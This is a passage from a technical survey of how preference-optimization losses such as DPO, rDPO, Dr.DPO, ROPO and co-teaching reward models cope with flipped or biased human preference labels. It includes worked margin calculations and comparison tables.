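- The reference model must give every response a nonzero probability, and the responses must not all be equally good.

The coverage condition is the hardest to meet, because a typical dataset includes only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. In the example with four responses, where nobody compares A with B, a symmetric loss would push all three observed margins toward infinity and leave the order of A and B undetermined.

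### When errors favor one side

Nishimori and colleagues also consider flip rates that depend on whether the first or the second response is better. Suppose the first response is better in 80% of pairs, and labelers never get these wrong but flip half of the others. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Because swapping the two responses also swaps the label, Nishimori and colleagues treat this one-sided noise as equivalent to random flips at a rate of 10%.

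The equivalence holds if a response's position is independent of its content, for example because the developer shuffled the responses. It does not cover the paper's motivating case, an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's. Every pair in which the older model did better would be mislabeled, and no loss function could recover the correct preferences from the labels alone.

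Labeling errors that favor one feature can reverse preferences even at flip rates below one half. Natarajan and colleagues derive how unequal flip rates move the decision threshold, and their formula applies directly to length. Suppose labelers always record a preference for the longer response correctly but flip 40% of preferences for the shorter one. If people truly prefer the longer response with probability p, it is preferred in a share p + 0.4(1−p) of the labels, which exceeds one half when p is above 1/6. With unlimited data, DPO would therefore favor the longer response even when nearly five in six people prefer the shorter one.

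A developer who knew both flip rates could correct for this by counting the longer response as better only when it wins more than 70% of the labels. Natarajan and colleagues prove that weighting the two kinds of error differently has this effect. A correction that uses a single flip rate for the whole dataset cannot do this, because it has to depend on which response is longer.

### A separate flip rate for each pair

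*When Human Preferences Flip*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, proposes FA-DPO, which uses the forward loss but gives each pair its own flip rate. A pair with an estimated rate of 0.5 has no influence on training. If the estimated rate is above 0.5, the model learns the opposite of the label.

A logistic regression estimates the flip rates from six features of each pair of responses: their average length and the difference in length, the average log-probability the language model gives them and the difference in log-probability, and their average DPO reward and the size of the reward margin. After a warm-up in which the regression learns from the partly trained language model, training alternates between the regression and the language model.

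The paper proves two results about this procedure. If the flip rates are correct, the best model on the noisy data is also the best model on clean data. If the language model already predicts the true preferences, the regression quickly converges to the correct flip rates, provided that the features are bounded and do not duplicate one another. Each result assumes that either the flip rates or the model is already correct, so neither shows that two wrong estimates will correct each other when training alternates between them.

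A deeper obstacle is that the labels for a pair show only how often each response wins, and many combinations of preference and flip rate produce the same win rate. Each combination below produces labels that favor A 74% of the time.

| True preference for A | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| 74% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0.26 |

Collecting more labels for the pair would measure the 74% more precisely but wouldn't show which row is right. FA-DPO can choose between them only because it assumes flip rates follow a simple function of its six features. If real errors follow another pattern, the regression may count honest disagreement as flips, or flips as honest disagreement.

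The features also limit which errors the method can represent. Swapping the two responses changes none of the six, so the estimated flip rate does not depend on which response the label favors. The regression can learn that labelers make more mistakes on long answers, but not that their mistakes favor the longer answer.

### Is it safe to overestimate the flip rate?

Since nobody knows the flip rate exactly, it would help if errors in one direction did no harm. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, make such a claim for a loss they call UDPO, and for a counterpart for reward models:

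UDPO loss = −log [ (e^m + a) / (e^m + 1) ], with a = ε / (1−ε)

They derive it by working out how flips distort the best-fitting margin and then inverting that distortion. The result is equivalent to forward correction. Multiplying the fraction by 1−ε gives (1−ε) σ(m) + ε σ(−m), so the two losses differ only by a constant, which does not affect training.

The claim about overestimation therefore concerns forward correction in general. According to the plain-language summary of *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* on the ICML conference site, the model still learns the true preferences even if developers overestimate the noise. The proof, however, assumes that people prefer the better response with probability 1. The correct margin is then infinite, and overestimating ε also gives an infinite margin. A simulation in the paper, in which a model trained for 40%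 noise also works at 20%, makes the same assumption.

The result changes when the true preference is 90%, as in the example with a flip rate of 0.2.

| Flip rate used in the loss | Preference that the model learns | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 3.89 |
| 0.26 or more | 100% | Infinite |

Overestimating the flip rate by six percentage points is enough to turn a 90% preference into certainty. Wang and colleagues show in another proof that the best margin is finite only if the less popular response wins a share of the labels larger than the flip rate set in the loss. At a setting of 0.3, every true preference above 83% would get the same infinite margin as a unanimous one. The margin still favors the right response, which Wang and colleagues prove for any setting below one half, but it no longer distinguishes strong preferences from overwhelming ones.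 In DPO, an infinite margin also means that the penalty for drifting away from the reference model no longer restrains the model. In practice, the pull toward a larger margin weakens as the margin grows, so stopping training early would limit the damage.

Forward correction tolerates overestimates better than rDPO. With an assumed flip rate of 0.3 in the same example, rDPO's target preference is (0.74 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 110%. No margin can produce that, so the average rDPO loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. The forward loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so it cannot fall below zero.

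Wang and colleagues extend their result to flip rates that vary by pair. They set the single rate in the loss no lower than the highest flip rate of any pair. This relies on the same assumption about unanimous preferences, which is least plausible for ambiguous pairs. And if labelers get some pairs wrong nearly half the time, the rate has to be close to one half for the whole dataset, which turns almost every true preference into certainty.

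### How much data the flips cost

The main guarantee for rDPO limits how far the trained model's average reward can fall short of the best possible. When the responses in the data are varied enough, the gap is at most on the order of

1/(1−2ε) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of trained parameters and n the number of pairs. The factor 1/(1−2ε) is the cost of the flips. To make up for it, a developer needs 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs.

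| Flip rate | Error bound grows by a factor of | Pairs needed grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 25 |

Other methods would also need more labels, because the flips remove information. When the flip rate is 0.2, a 60% preference for the better response becomes 56% in the labels. The lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6, so detecting it takes about (10/6)² = 2.8 times as many labels.

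The guarantee assumes random flips at a known rate and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. It covers models in which training adjusts only a final layer, with bounded parameters, on top of fixed features. It also requires the reference model's responses to vary along every direction of those features. When the whole neural network is trained, part of the bound on the parameter error does not shrink with more data. The theorem does not show that rDPO beats DPO on noisy labels, because Chowdhury and colleagues derive a bound for DPO only on clean labels.

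Im and Li instead study how well uncorrected losses, including DPO, perform when labels are flipped. They analyze a model partway through training, before the loss has fallen far, because developers usually stop early to avoid overfitting. In their setting, each prompt is a point on a sphere in d dimensions, and the points form two clusters. There are two possible responses, one correct for every prompt in the first cluster and the other for every prompt in the second.

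Their theorem states that, with high probability, the share of new prompts on which the model gets the order wrong is at most a constant times

exp( −dγ² / (5(2+γ)) )

where γ measures how tight the clusters are. The flip rate does not appear in this expression. It only has to stay below one half by a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√N as the number of examples N grows. Plain DPO can thus tolerate 40% random flips if the clusters are tight and the dataset is large. Early training moves the model along the average of the labeled examples, and random flips shorten that average without changing its direction. The number of examples needed again grows at least as fast as 1/(1−2ε)².

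The strength of this guarantee depends on the geometry. With γ = 1/8, the exponential is about 0.002 in 4,096 dimensions, the size of Llama's internal representations, but 0.47 in 512 dimensions, which guarantees almost nothing. Im and Li checked their assumptions on statements that express a single attitude, such as a wish to remove safety precautions, and found that the model's representations of these statements formed tight clusters. Pairs of long answers to varied prompts, where no single response is right for half the dataset, are much less orderly.

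The theorem also covers vague judgment, in which labelers make more mistakes when the responses are closer in reward. Im and Li convert the degree of vagueness into an equivalent flip rate, and the same results then hold with small corrections. This works because prompts in tight, well-separated clusters rarely have responses that are close in reward, so we can infer little from the theorem about a dataset with many near-ties.

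They also expect the theorem to hold when each example has its own flip rate, with the average rate replacing ε. That would be a safe assumption if the rates were unrelated to the content. If flips were concentrated on one kind of prompt, they could change the direction of the average vector as well as its length.

### Where a value for the flip rate could come from

The most common approach is to try several values of ε and keep the one that works best. Chowdhury and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and chose 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy on held-out labels. Those labels contain errors too, but if they are flipped at random with probability ε, the measured accuracy is ε + (1−2ε) times the true accuracy, so a better model still scores higher.

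This procedure finds a setting that trains well, which may differ from the actual error rate. Accuracy depends only on the signs of the margins, and with ample data every setting below one half gives the same signs. So the selected value may mainly reflect how each version of the loss behaves with limited data. Judging by Min and colleagues' recheck of HH-RLHF, 0.1 is probably too low for at least part of the dataset.

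A developer could also mix in pairs with an indisputable answer, such as whether a leap year has 366 or 364 days, and count how often labelers get them wrong. Since the true preference for the correct answer is known to be 100%, the share of wrong labels is the flip rate on these easy questions. If labelers make more mistakes on hard questions, this estimate will be too low for the pairs that most need correcting.

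Checking a random sample by hand avoids this problem, but the sample has to be large. In the recheck of HH-RLHF, a sample of 100 pairs left a range of 8% to 21% for the flip rate in one part of the dataset. Suppose the true rate is 13% and people prefer A to B 90% of the time, so that the correct margin is 2.20. A correction based on 8% would give a margin of 1.75, and one based on 21% would give an infinite margin. Checking about 1,100 pairs would narrow the range to roughly 11–15% and the corrected margin to between 1.99 and 2.48. Even then, the checkers would miss any errors they share with the original labelers.

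## Mathematical analysis of margins and confidence weights

A correction with a single flip rate treats every label as equally likely to be wrong. But an annotator may be certain about one pair and guess on the next. A loss can account for this by setting a wider target margin for the more certain pairs, or by giving them more weight. Both approaches need a measure of confidence in each label, and the source of that measure largely determines which errors a method can handle.

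### Three sources of confidence

Developers can ask annotators how strongly they prefer the chosen response. They can collect several judgments of the same pair, from people or models, and count the votes. Or they can use the margin of the model being trained, which is large and positive when the model scores the chosen response far above the rejected one.

Annotators' votes are most informative when their mistakes are independent. Suppose three annotators each pick the wrong response 20% of the time. When all three agree, they are wrong in 1.5% of cases. When they split two to one, the majority is wrong in 20% of cases, no better than a single annotator, because two opposing votes cancel out.

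Only the third option uses the model to assess its own training data. It adds almost no computation, since training computes the margin anyway, and it can reveal labeling errors that nobody noticed. However, as with forward correction, the model's errors also affect its confidence.

### Target margins from annotators' ratings

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models of that name, describes a reward model that uses stated strength. Annotators chose between two responses and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with the last option also covering "unsure". The loss was

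loss = −log σ(m − γ)

where the target margin γ is larger for stronger ratings. The pull on a pair's margin changes from σ(−m) to σ(γ − m).

| Target γ | Pull at m = −2 | Pull at m = 0 | Pull at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary loss) | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

Lambert gives an example with a target of 3, the difference between ratings of 5 and 2 for the two responses. The gradient with respect to m still has magnitude 0.5 when m reaches the target γ, and it fades only beyond that.

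A large target margin makes a wrong label more harmful. Raising γ from 0 to 1 increases the pull of a mislabeled pair at m = −2 only from 0.88 to 0.95, because the pull was already close to its maximum of 1. The harm is greater once the model has started to fit the wrong label, since at m = 2 the same change more than doubles the pull.

A target margin also widens the margin that fits the data best, as rDPO does. In the earlier example, where random flips lower the preferred response's share of labels from 90% to 74%, ordinary training settles at a margin of 1.05. With a target of 1 for every label, the best margin is 1.71, which is closer to the correct value of 2.20.

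This use of stated strength is safest when annotators rarely make mistakes on the pairs they rate as clear. *Llama 2* provides some indirect evidence on how often they do. On its own test set, the safety reward model matched 94.3% of the labels rated "significantly better" but only 55.3% of those in the weakest category. For the helpfulness model, the figures were 80.7% and 54.7%. Errors that no model could predict can therefore make up at most 5.7% of the strongest safety labels and 19.3% of the strongest helpfulness labels. These limits do not cover systematic labeler bias. For example, if annotators rate flattery "significantly better" than a correction, the wrong labels get the largest targets.

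According to *Llama 2*, adding a margin to the loss improved the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on pairs with clearly different responses. Meta later dropped the margin because its gains diminished as the amount of data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta still removed pairs with similar responses before training the reward model. This filtering handles some ambiguous pairs without a special loss.

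### Strength estimated by ten reward models

Many datasets have no ratings of preference strength. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates it by training ten reward models on the same labels in different random orders, then averaging the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses for each pair. On the HH-RLHF training set, this average, written μ here, was below zero for about a quarter of the pairs, even though the models had trained on those labels.

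They use μ in several ways. One is to make it the target margin. Another is to flip the labels with a negative μ first and then apply the target. A third replaces the label with a soft one, so that the chosen response has a target probability of σ(μ):

loss = −σ(μ) log σ(m) − [1 − σ(μ)] log σ(−m)

The pull of this loss is σ(μ) − σ(m), which is zero when m = μ. The table applies the formulas to three pairs from the paper, assuming a new model whose margin is still zero. A negative number means training favors the rejected response.

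| Chosen and rejected responses | μ | Ordinary pull | Pull with target μ | Pull with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's a tough one" chosen over detailed advice on studying for a test | −5.86 | 0.50 | 0.003 | −0.50 |
| One question about a running plan chosen over a similar question | 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Refusal to share a singer's home address chosen over an offer to share it | 9.16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

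A target margin of zero gives the ordinary loss, so it does not reduce the influence of the ambiguous pair in the middle row. The soft label removes nearly all of that pair's influence and reverses the label in the first row.

The soft-label loss no longer depends directly on the recorded label. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the sign of both μ and m, which leaves the loss unchanged. The label affects the final model only through the ten reward models, whose average prediction the final model learns to reproduce.

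Training ten models in different orders averages out the effect of order, but all ten learn from the same labels and can pick up the same bias. Wang and colleagues tested the estimate by having GPT-4 label the HH-RLHF validation set and sorting the pairs by μ into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the original labels in the group with the highest μ, 54.4% in the group closest to zero, and 16.4% in the lowest group. The estimate therefore predicts well which labels GPT-4 would reject, but it is less clear how many of those labels are wrong, because GPT-4 and the reward models may both favor long answers. In the study-advice example, a long answer lost to a four-word reply, and reversing the label seems right. The same procedure could reverse a correct label that favors a short, accurate answer.

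### Comparing the strength of two preferences

Annotators who agree on which response is better may still give inconsistent scores. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, suggest asking which of two preferences is stronger. Someone might, for example, prefer 366 to 364 as the number of days in a leap year more strongly than they prefer "Ash" to "Pebble" as a kitten's name. The loss in their method, DPO-PoP, is

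loss = −log σ(m_strong − target)

where the target is the model's own margin on the weaker pair, limited to a range from 0 to a fixed maximum. To keep the target stable, a slowly updated copy of the model computes it. Training changes only the margin of the stronger pair. Otherwise, the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

In DPO-PoP, an outside judge decides which preference is stronger, and the model's margin on the weaker pair determines the target for the stronger one. Every DPO margin is zero at the start of training, so every target is also zero and the stronger pair is trained as in DPO. The targets rise as the margins on weaker pairs grow, and without an upper limit, this made training unstable.

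The target never goes below zero, so it cannot reduce a pair's influence. Ambiguous pairs instead lose influence because a pair trains the model only when its preference is the stronger of the two being compared. If comparisons are drawn at random, a preference stronger than 90% of the others is used in about 90% of its comparisons, and one stronger than 10% is used in about 10%. A mislabeled pair that the judge considers a strong preference will therefore be used often, usually with a positive target.

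The method is meant to make annotation easier, but Chittepu and colleagues did not test it with human annotators. Their comparisons came either from UltraFeedback's existing scores, which language models had assigned, or from a language model acting as annotator.

A simpler alternative to a target margin is to multiply −log σ(m) by the strength of the preference. For a mislabeled pair with a strength of 3 and a margin m of −2, the gradient with respect to m then has a magnitude of 3 × σ(2) ≈ 2.64. With a target margin of 3, the magnitude is σ(3 + 2) ≈ 0.99. A target margin therefore limits the influence of a confidently wrong label, because σ cannot exceed 1, whereas multiplying the loss lets that influence grow in proportion to the strength.

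### Targets from the model's own margin

Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, set the target from the margin of the model being trained. Their method, γ-PO, uses the loss −log σ(m − γᵢ), with a separate target γᵢ for each pair. It starts from a base target γ₀ and chooses the individual targets to minimize the average loss plus a penalty for unequal targets, keeping their average at γ₀. A setting τ controls the strength of the penalty. The solution satisfies

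log(γᵢ/γ₀) = c − (γ₀/τ) σ(γᵢ − mᵢ)

where c is the same for every pair in the calculation. A larger margin gives a larger target. Sun and colleagues therefore describe γ-PO as prioritizing high-confidence pairs and suppressing noise from ambiguous ones.

That is true only in comparison with a fixed target. The equation implies that when a pair's margin rises by 1, its target rises by less than 1. The difference γᵢ − mᵢ therefore falls as the margin rises, and so does the pull σ(γᵢ − mᵢ). At any setting, the pull in γ-PO is still strongest on the pairs whose margins most contradict the label.

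The adjustment appears to be very small at the published settings. Since σ lies between 0 and 1, the largest target is at most e^(γ₀/τ) times the smallest. Sun and colleagues list γ₀ = 0.4 and τ = 10 for Llama 3. If these values enter the formula as printed, the targets differ by at most about 4%. They also report that most targets stay close to γ₀. A fixed target would therefore produce nearly the same pulls, though the method may still improve on plain DPO.

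The paper presents γ-PO as label smoothing that adapts to each pair. The proof solves for the smoothing rate ε that would give the same loss as a change in the target margin. But training follows the gradient of the loss, and a higher target margin strengthens the gradient toward the labeled preference while more smoothing weakens it. This is true even on pairs with a positive margin, where both changes raise the loss.

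Most of the paper's tests apply γ-PO to SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO computes the margin from the average log-probability per token, so a pair can have a large margin before any training on the preference labels, because the starting model gives one response a higher probability. The confidence in such a pair comes from the starting model and not from the labels.

### Weights that fall when the model disagrees

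Two other methods change the balance of pulls much more. Dr.DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, replaces the average of −log σ(m) with

loss = −β′ log [ average of σ(m)^(1/β′) ]

This is equivalent to multiplying each pair's ordinary pull by a weight:

weight = σ(m)^(1/β′) / average of σ(m)^(1/β′)

A pair gets a low weight when the model gives its label a low probability. Lowering β′, a setting separate from DPO's β, makes the weights more unequal. A very large β′ turns the method back into DPO. Wu and colleagues recommend β′ = 1 as a default.

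At the default β′ = 1, the Dr.DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the average of σ(m). Minimizing it over the whole dataset is the same as minimizing the average of σ(−m), the symmetric sigmoid loss. Dr.DPO therefore tolerates random flips as well as that loss does, and is equally prone to turning a slight preference into certainty. With small batches, the average varies from batch to batch, so the match is only approximate.

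Wu and colleagues illustrate the weights with one clean pair and one flipped pair, to which the model gives log-probabilities of −0.1 and −1, respectively. Their example uses β′ = 0.1, which gives weights of 2.0 and almost zero, but at the default of 1 the weights are 1.42 and 0.58. Multiplying these default weights by the ordinary DPO gradient weights still gives the flipped pair 2.7 times the influence of the clean one, compared with 6.6 times under DPO alone.

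ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, adds the sigmoid loss to the DPO loss:

loss = 4α/(1+α)² × [ −log σ(m) + α σ(−m) ]

pull = 4α/(1+α)² × σ(−m) [1 + α σ(m)]

The factor in front scales the largest pull to 1. With α = 14, the value in Liang and colleagues' main experiments, the pull is greatest at a margin of about −0.14. As the disagreement grows, the pull falls toward 0.25 rather than zero because of the DPO term. They keep this term partly because it leads to less extreme probabilities, which they suggest could help avoid discrimination against minorities. They also note that strong pulls from contradicted labels may be useful when the data are clean.

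The full method also discards the pairs with the highest loss. Liang and colleagues argue that the sigmoid loss separates clean pairs from flipped ones better than the DPO loss. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and people prefer the better response 60% of the time. A fully trained DPO model would then give a clean label a probability of 54% and a flipped one 46%. An error of four percentage points on each could erase the difference. With the sigmoid loss, the ideal probabilities are 100% and 0%, which leaves much more room for error.

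This advantage comes entirely from training. For any given model, both losses fall as the probability of the label rises, so they rank the pairs in the same order. Switching to the sigmoid loss only when choosing which pairs to discard would make no difference.

### The pulls side by side

The pulls of γ-PO and Dr.DPO depend on the other pairs in the calculation, so their table values are for a batch of three pairs with margins of −2, 0 and 2. The last column is the pull at −2 divided by the pull at 2, which makes it easier to compare methods with different overall scales.

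| Method and setting | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | None (opposite signs) |
| γ-PO, γ₀ = 0.4, τ = 10 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 5.4 |
| Fixed target, γ = 1 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.5 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Dr.DPO, β′ = 1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Dr.DPO, β′ = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

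DPO, cDPO, γ-PO and the fixed target all give the most weight to the pair that the model ranks against its label. ROPO still gives that pair somewhat more weight than the one at m = 2. Dr.DPO weights the two equally at its default setting, but at β′ = 0.5 it gives much more weight to the pair that the model already ranks as labeled.

ROPO and default Dr.DPO both produce their largest gradients near a margin of zero. Early in training, such a margin may mean only that the model has not learned the pair yet. Later, it may mean that the responses are equally good, in which case the largest gradients come from labels with no useful information. Cho and colleagues make the related criticism that most methods for noisy preferences do not explicitly handle pairs that give little information about which response is better.

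The methods also converge to different margins. The next table gives these margins for the earlier example, in which people prefer A 90% of the time and 74% of the labels favor it. It assumes unlimited labels and leaves out ROPO's filtering.

| Method and setting | Probability that the model gives A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 1.05 |
| γ-PO, γ₀ = 0.4, τ = 10 | 78% | 1.27 |
| Fixed target, γ = 1 | 85% | 1.71 |
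| Dr.DPO, β′ = 2 | 89% | 2.09 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 97% | 3.32 |
| Dr.DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | Infinite |

Dr.DPO with β′ = 2 comes close to the true 90% only by coincidence, because it doubles whatever margin DPO would reach. If no labels were flipped, it would turn a true preference of 90% into 99%.

When β′ is below 1, the result of Dr.DPO training depends on the model's initial preferences. Suppose a group of similar pairs share one margin, and 70% of their labels favor the correct response. At β′ = 0.5, training moves the model toward that response only if the model already gives it a probability above 30%. Below that point, the wrong labels get enough weight to overcome the correct majority, and the model becomes certain of the wrong answer. At β′ = 1, training always moves the model toward the response that most labels favor. The 0.5 setting, which Wu and colleagues describe as a conservative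 choice that reduces the influence of noisy pairs, is safe only if the model's initial preferences are roughly right.

### Why the model and the label disagree

Whether a label that the model contradicts should have more or less influence depends on which of the two is more likely to be wrong. DPO, fixed targets and γ-PO make sense if the model is usually wrong. Dr.DPO and ROPO are better suited to data in which strong disagreement usually means the label is wrong.

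With random flips and a model whose margins match people's true preferences, it is possible to calculate which case applies. A label is more likely flipped than not once the margin falls below

m = −log[(1−ε)/ε]

This threshold is −2.94 for a flip rate of 5% and −1.39 for a flip rate of 20%. At a margin of −2, 72% of the labels would therefore be unflipped at the 5% rate, but only 35% at the 20% rate. Dr.DPO and ROPO use no estimate of the flip rate, so at fixed settings they treat both datasets alike. A developer would have to adjust β′ or α to the amount of noise.

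The calculation fails when the model has learned a bias. In the earlier example, labelers flip 40% of the preferences for the shorter response and none for the longer one, so every label that favors a shorter response is correct. But a model that has learned to favor length may give many of these correct labels negative margins, and Dr.DPO and ROPO would then reduce their influence relative to the rest.

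Disagreement can also come from people whose views are rare in the dataset. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a method to keep a model useful when its users' preferences differ from those of the people who labeled the data. The method uses distributionally robust optimization, which optimizes for the least favorable case across a range of possible preference models.

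Wu and colleagues derive Dr.DPO from the same theory, but their formula uses the weights that make the labels look most probable, the most favorable case. Reversing the formula would give each pair a weight proportional to 1/σ(m) at β′ = 1. The loss gradient with respect to m would then be about 55 times as large for a pair at m = −2 as for one at m = 2. This would help protect minority preferences but also greatly increase the influence of accidental clicks.

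A developer can estimate how often pairs with strongly negative margins are mislabeled by having people recheck a random sample of them. If 65% of these pairs are mislabeled, a sample of 100 would put the share between about 55% and 74%, which is enough to show that most are mislabeled. This holds only if the checkers do not share the original labelers' bias.

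## Methods that estimate which labels are wrong: selection, peer review and correction

Methods such as Dr.DPO give less weight to pairs whose labels conflict with the model's ranking, without estimating whether each label is wrong. Other methods do estimate this, then leave suspect pairs out of training, reverse their labels or reduce their influence. The true preferences are unknown, so each of these methods needs another signal to judge the labels against.

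| Method | Signal used in place of the truth | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Co-teaching, CRM | Low loss in a second model | A peer trained on the same labels |
| SelectiveRM | Agreement with predictions for similar responses | The model in training, with similarity measured by a fixed model |
| RE-PO | Probability of the label, adjusted for the annotator's reliability | The model in training |
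| PLC-DPO | Margin compared with those of other pairs | The model in training |
| PerpCorrect | How likely a model is to write each response | A separate model, first trained on about 50 trusted pairs |
| wDPO, now CompassDPO | DPO margin | The model in training |
| Meta-reweighted DPO | Same preference after rewording the prompt | The model in training |

Only PerpCorrect needs trusted labels to decide which pairs are suspect. The other methods mostly rely on what a model has learned from the labels that contain the errors. This can work because of the order in which networks learn.

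### Why models learn wrong labels late

A network tends to fit patterns that many examples share before it memorizes exceptions. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs in which one response corrects a false claim and the other repeats it. The labels favor the correction in 80 pairs and the repetition in the other 20, where they were randomly flipped. At first every pair has equal influence on training, so the 80 correct labels outweigh the 20 flipped ones and the model learns to favor the correction in all 100 pairs. If it learned only this general rule, it would end up giving the correction a probability of 80%, with a loss of 0.22 on each correct label and 1.61 on each flipped one.

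To fit the flipped labels too, the model must learn details that set those 20 pairs apart, such as an odd phrase in a prompt. This takes longer, because few other pairs reinforce such details. Until then, a high loss is good evidence that a label is wrong. Selection therefore needs to start after the model has learned the general rule but before it has memorized many of the flipped labels, because memorized labels have low losses.

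Systematic labeler bias reverses this pattern. If labelers preferred the repetition in 60 of the 100 pairs because it flattered the user, the general rule would give a loss of 0.92 on each correct label and 0.51 on each wrong one. Small-loss selection would then discard the correct labels.

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, studied these patterns in HH-RLHF by recording each pair's loss over several rounds of training. They called the half of the pairs with the lowest average loss "robust" and the other half "non-robust". Separately, they called the half whose loss varied most "ambiguous", and it included many pairs whose responses people find hard to tell apart. Language models did better when their reward model was trained on the robust half than when it was trained on the full dataset. Each group is half the dataset by definition, so its size is not an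 estimate of the error rate.

In one non-robust example, a user who has just bought their first cat asks what they need. The labeler chose "What do you want to know?" over a long reply about food, warmth and safety. The label looks wrong, though a learned bias toward long answers could also have caused the high loss. In another example, a user asks for a good place to hide evidence, and the labeler chose a response that offers suggestions over one that refuses. That label may be an error if the labeler was judging harmlessness, but not if they were judging helpfulness.

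### Co-teaching and peer review

A model that selects its own training data can reinforce its own errors, a loop known as self-confirmation. Once the model has memorized a wrong label, its loss on that pair is low, so it keeps selecting the pair. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains two networks side by side to weaken this loop. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them.

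Suppose A has memorized a flipped label and passes the example to B, which then takes a training step on the error. If B has not memorized that label, its loss is probably high, so B does not select the example for A, and A stops reinforcing the mistake. If each network had independently memorized 10% of the flipped labels, only 1% of them would have been memorized by both. However, both networks will learn a bias that runs through the labels, even though they may memorize different random errors.

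Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adapts co-teaching to preference pairs. It trains two reward models, and each pass through the data has three steps:

1. One reward model computes the margin of every pair, and the method sorts the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest.
2. In each batch, both reward models compute their losses, and each selects the share 1−η of pairs with the lowest loss.
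3. Each reward model takes a training step on the pairs that the other selected.

The sorting creates a curriculum that moves from easy pairs to hard ones and is meant to keep the two reward models at a similar level. Noisy labels influence both models from the start, and Zhang and colleagues argue that exchanging selections without this coordination can spread errors from one model to the other.

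The value η is the fraction of pairs to drop. Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 for the original labels and for data with 20% random flips, and 0.3 for data with 40%. With 40% flipped and 30% dropped, even a perfect selection would leave 10 flipped pairs in every 70, or 14%. They suggest that developers estimate the error rate by having experts or a stronger model relabel a random 5% of the data. Those trusted labels would help set η, but the peers would still select the pairs to drop.

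The curriculum may partly undo the selection. The published algorithm appears to take each batch as a consecutive slice of the sorted list. If the sorting perfectly separated clean pairs from flipped ones, the last batches would contain only flipped pairs, and CRM would still train on 70% of each. If 40% of the full dataset were flipped, 40% of the selected pairs would be too. The reward models train for two passes. Before the first, they have learned little about the preferences, so the initial order is probably close to random. Much of the useful filtering may therefore happen during the first pass, when batches still contain both clean and flipped pairs.

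Training two three-billion-parameter models takes about 2.6 times the computation of training one. The developer then keeps whichever model does better on held-out data. CRM also works with DPO, where two language models select preference pairs for each other by their DPO losses. Zhang and colleagues also paired models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen. These models might share fewer errors from earlier training, but they would still learn from the same preference labels.

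### Agreement with similar responses

SelectiveRM, from Pan and colleagues, checks each label against the model's predictions for similar responses. It works with labels for single responses, such as 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, rather than preference pairs. The cost of matching the label of response i with the prediction for response j is

cost = ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ℓ(rᵢ, r̂ⱼ)

where zᵢ and zⱼ are embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of each prompt and response. The label is rᵢ, the prediction is r̂ⱼ, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. A match is therefore cheap only if the two responses are similar and the label fits the prediction.

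SelectiveRM uses optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets so that the total difference between paired items is as small as possible. Standard optimal transport matches every label, but SelectiveRM matches only a share κ and ignores the rest when it updates the model. Pan and colleagues found that κ works best at about one minus the error rate.

Suppose three similar responses have labels of 1, 1 and 0, and the model predicts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. Let the squared distance between any two responses be 0.05, and let ℓ be the squared difference between label and prediction. Matching the first two labels with their own predictions gives penalties of 0.01 and 0.04. The third label's penalty is 0.64 with its own prediction and higher with the others, so the method leaves it out if κ is two thirds. An unrelated response might have a prediction near 0, but its distance would make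 the penalty for matching it with the third label large.

The matching can also swap labels. Suppose two similar responses have labels of 1 and 0, while the model predicts 0.3 and 0.8. Matching each label with its own response's prediction gives a total squared error of 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13, while matching it with the other response's prediction gives 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13. Training then pushes the first response toward 0 and the second toward 1, which contradicts both labels and strengthens the model's existing predictions.

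If a batch contains no similar responses, SelectiveRM usually matches each label to the prediction for the same example, and the method becomes small-loss selection. This may happen often, since the best batch size in the paper's tests was 512 examples. On the HelpSteer dataset, the semantic distance reduced the error only from 0.065 to 0.063, while ordinary training had an error of 0.083.

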